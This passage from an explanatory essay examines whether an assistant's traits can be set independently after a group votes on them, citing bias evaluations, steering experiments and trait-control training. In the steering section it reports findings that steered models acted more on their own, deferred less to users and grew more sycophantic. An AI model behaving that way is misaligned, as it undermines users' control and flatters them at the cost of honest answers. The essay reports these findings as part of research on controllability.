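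In October 2025, OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* presented a different measure, based on about 500 questions that cover 100 topics from five political angles each. It counts as bias dismissing the user's view, amplifying it with charged language, stating political opinions as the model's own, covering one side more fully, and refusing without a good reason. By this measure, GPT-5 was about 30 percent less biased than earlier OpenAI models.

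OpenAI's definition of neutrality overlaps with the other attributes on our ballot. An assistant loses neutrality points for its caution if it declines every political question, for its tone if it warmly echoes an angry user, and for its directness if it frankly states its political opinions. If a group adopted this definition, some combinations of extreme scores on its ballot would be impossible, even if a developer could set the underlying behaviors separately. Anthropic reports refusals separately, but its score for even-handedness also depends on whether the model engaged with both requests.

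Neither company's test measures how neutrality affects factual accuracy. Both companies define neutrality so as to avoid a conflict with accuracy. OpenAI penalizes one-sided coverage only where several legitimate viewpoints exist, and Anthropic asks for multiple perspectives where there is no empirical or moral consensus. If the group instead defined neutrality as giving both parties' claims equal support, an assistant couldn't always be both neutral and accurate. For example, if one party misstated last year's crime rate, the assistant couldn't support that claim and still be accurate. The conflict thus seems to come mostly from how the attributes are defined, with some side effects of training and steering. It again involves two attributes, as does the conflict between neutrality and directness, which exists only if being direct includes taking sides.

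### Steering one trait without moving the others

Steering might be a good way to implement the group's vote, since each attribute, such as caution or warmth, would have its own direction and strength. Steering one attribute can have only a small effect on others. *PERSONA* (2026) reports an experiment with two correlated directions, for nervousness and carelessness. Steering a model toward nervousness also made it more careless, but the increase in carelessness was only 18 percent as large as the increase in nervousness.

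Suppose warmth and caution were linked about as strongly, so that each level of warmth above 5 lowered caution by 0.18 levels. The group still votes for (5,8), but the developer unknowingly builds (4.46,8). Ben now has a reason to lie, because he wants less caution and can get it by asking for more warmth. If he weights the attributes equally, his best strategy is to report a warmth of about 8.4, which reduces his loss by about 3 percent. His preferences and the vote are both separable, so the link between the attributes comes entirely from how the developer carried out the result.

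A developer who knows about the side effect can correct for it. Aiming for caution 5.54 would give 5 at warmth 8, and Ben would no longer have a reason to lie. The correction fails only near the edge of the scale, so a side effect of this kind removes some corners of the box but leaves the middle intact. To build (10,10), for example, the developer would have to aim for caution 10.9, which may be beyond the model's range.

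Several methods try to prevent the interference. *Orthogonal and Parametrized Multi-Attribute Steering of LLMs* (2026) explains that when two directions are correlated, pushing along both can overshoot or undershoot, and setting the second trait can partly undo the first. Making the directions perpendicular reduces both problems. *Controllable and explainable personality sliders for LLMs at inference time* (2026) introduces a method that trains the directions one after another to prevent interference, and applies it to five personality traits at once.

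Other experiments are less encouraging, because directions meant for different traits can change the same behavior. *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors* (2026) covers five traits, including persistence and attitude to risk. Every direction mainly made the model act more on its own and defer less to the user. The persistence direction affected independent action more than twice as strongly as it affected persistence. In *Valence-Arousal Subspace in LLMs* (2026), steering models upward along a single direction associated with emotional arousal made them refuse less and agree more with users' opinions. In a test on political opinions, agreement ranged from 61 to 84 percent, depending on how the models were steered.

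Siu and colleagues measured such disturbances more broadly, with five steering methods and 18 datasets. All five methods disturbed behaviors they were not aimed at. Sycophancy and other social behaviors worsened most, by up to 76 percent, and steering models to stop refusing often impaired their moral judgment. The size of the disturbance depended on the model, the method and the target behavior.

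*What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026) suggests that whether traits can be set independently depends on which traits are combined. In its tests, traits that a model already showed by default stayed stable when combined with others, and two traits interfered destructively only when steering could readily change both. If this holds generally, a developer should check the specific pairs on the ballot, since results for one pair may be a poor guide to another.

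### Training and tone settings

Training on several attributes at once can also loosen the links between them. In *A Course Correction in Steerability Evaluation*, Chang, Schnabel and colleagues (2025) asked models to rewrite texts, for example to make them harder to read but less formal. Difficult texts are usually formal, and the models handled such requests worse than requests to make a text both harder to read and more formal. When asked only to make a text harder to read, they tended to make it more formal too.

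The desired combinations were rare but possible. Picking the best of many attempts brought a model closer to the request, and training it to hit its targets brought it closer still. For changes to difficulty or formality, training reduced the average error from 0.30 to 0.12, compared with 0.21 for the best of 128 attempts by the model without this training.

Training also removed nearly all of the difference in side effects between requests that follow the usual correlation and requests that go against it, but mainly because side effects on the first kind rose from 0.22 to 0.32. Side effects on the second kind barely changed. The trained model was more accurate overall, but it still didn't control the two attributes independently.

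Consumer products already offer separate settings. OpenAI's *Characteristics in ChatGPT* tells users how to choose more, less or the default amount of warmth, enthusiasm, emoji, and headers and lists, which makes 81 combinations. OpenAI says that these settings don't change the assistant's capabilities, and in *Intellectual freedom by design* it says that its tone controls "don't change the facts". Neither page gives measurements to support these claims. Ibrahim and colleagues found that instructing a model to be warm could reduce its accuracy, though less and less consistently than training it to be warm.

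Still, these settings cover style and allow only one step in each direction from the default, a much narrower range than a scale from 0 to 10. A developer is more likely to be able to build every combination in that range than every combination of extremes. A group that isn't sure the extreme combinations can be built could vote on a narrower range for each attribute.

### Limits on three attributes

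None of these experiments tests for three attributes where a developer can achieve any two together but not all three. Such limits matter more than limits on pairs, because they can make the medians infeasible together even when every voter asks for a feasible combination.

A limit on answer length could prevent a group from setting attributes independently. Suppose the group limits answers to 100 words, of which the information itself takes 40. A safety warning, a few sympathetic words and a summary of the opposing view take 30 words each. Any two of them fit, but all three would bring the answer to 130 words. If Ana, Ben and Chloe each want a different pair, every element wins by two votes to one, and the resulting answer is too long. The group could remove this conflict by allowing longer answers.

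A developer can test whether attributes can be set independently by trying to build an assistant for every combination of extremes. If caution, warmth and neutrality can each be set low or high, there are eight combinations. If all eight assistants behave as intended, and those with levels in between do too, the group can vote on each attribute separately. Ten attributes would have 1,024 combinations, so the developer would have to test a sample or concentrate on the attributes most likely to conflict.
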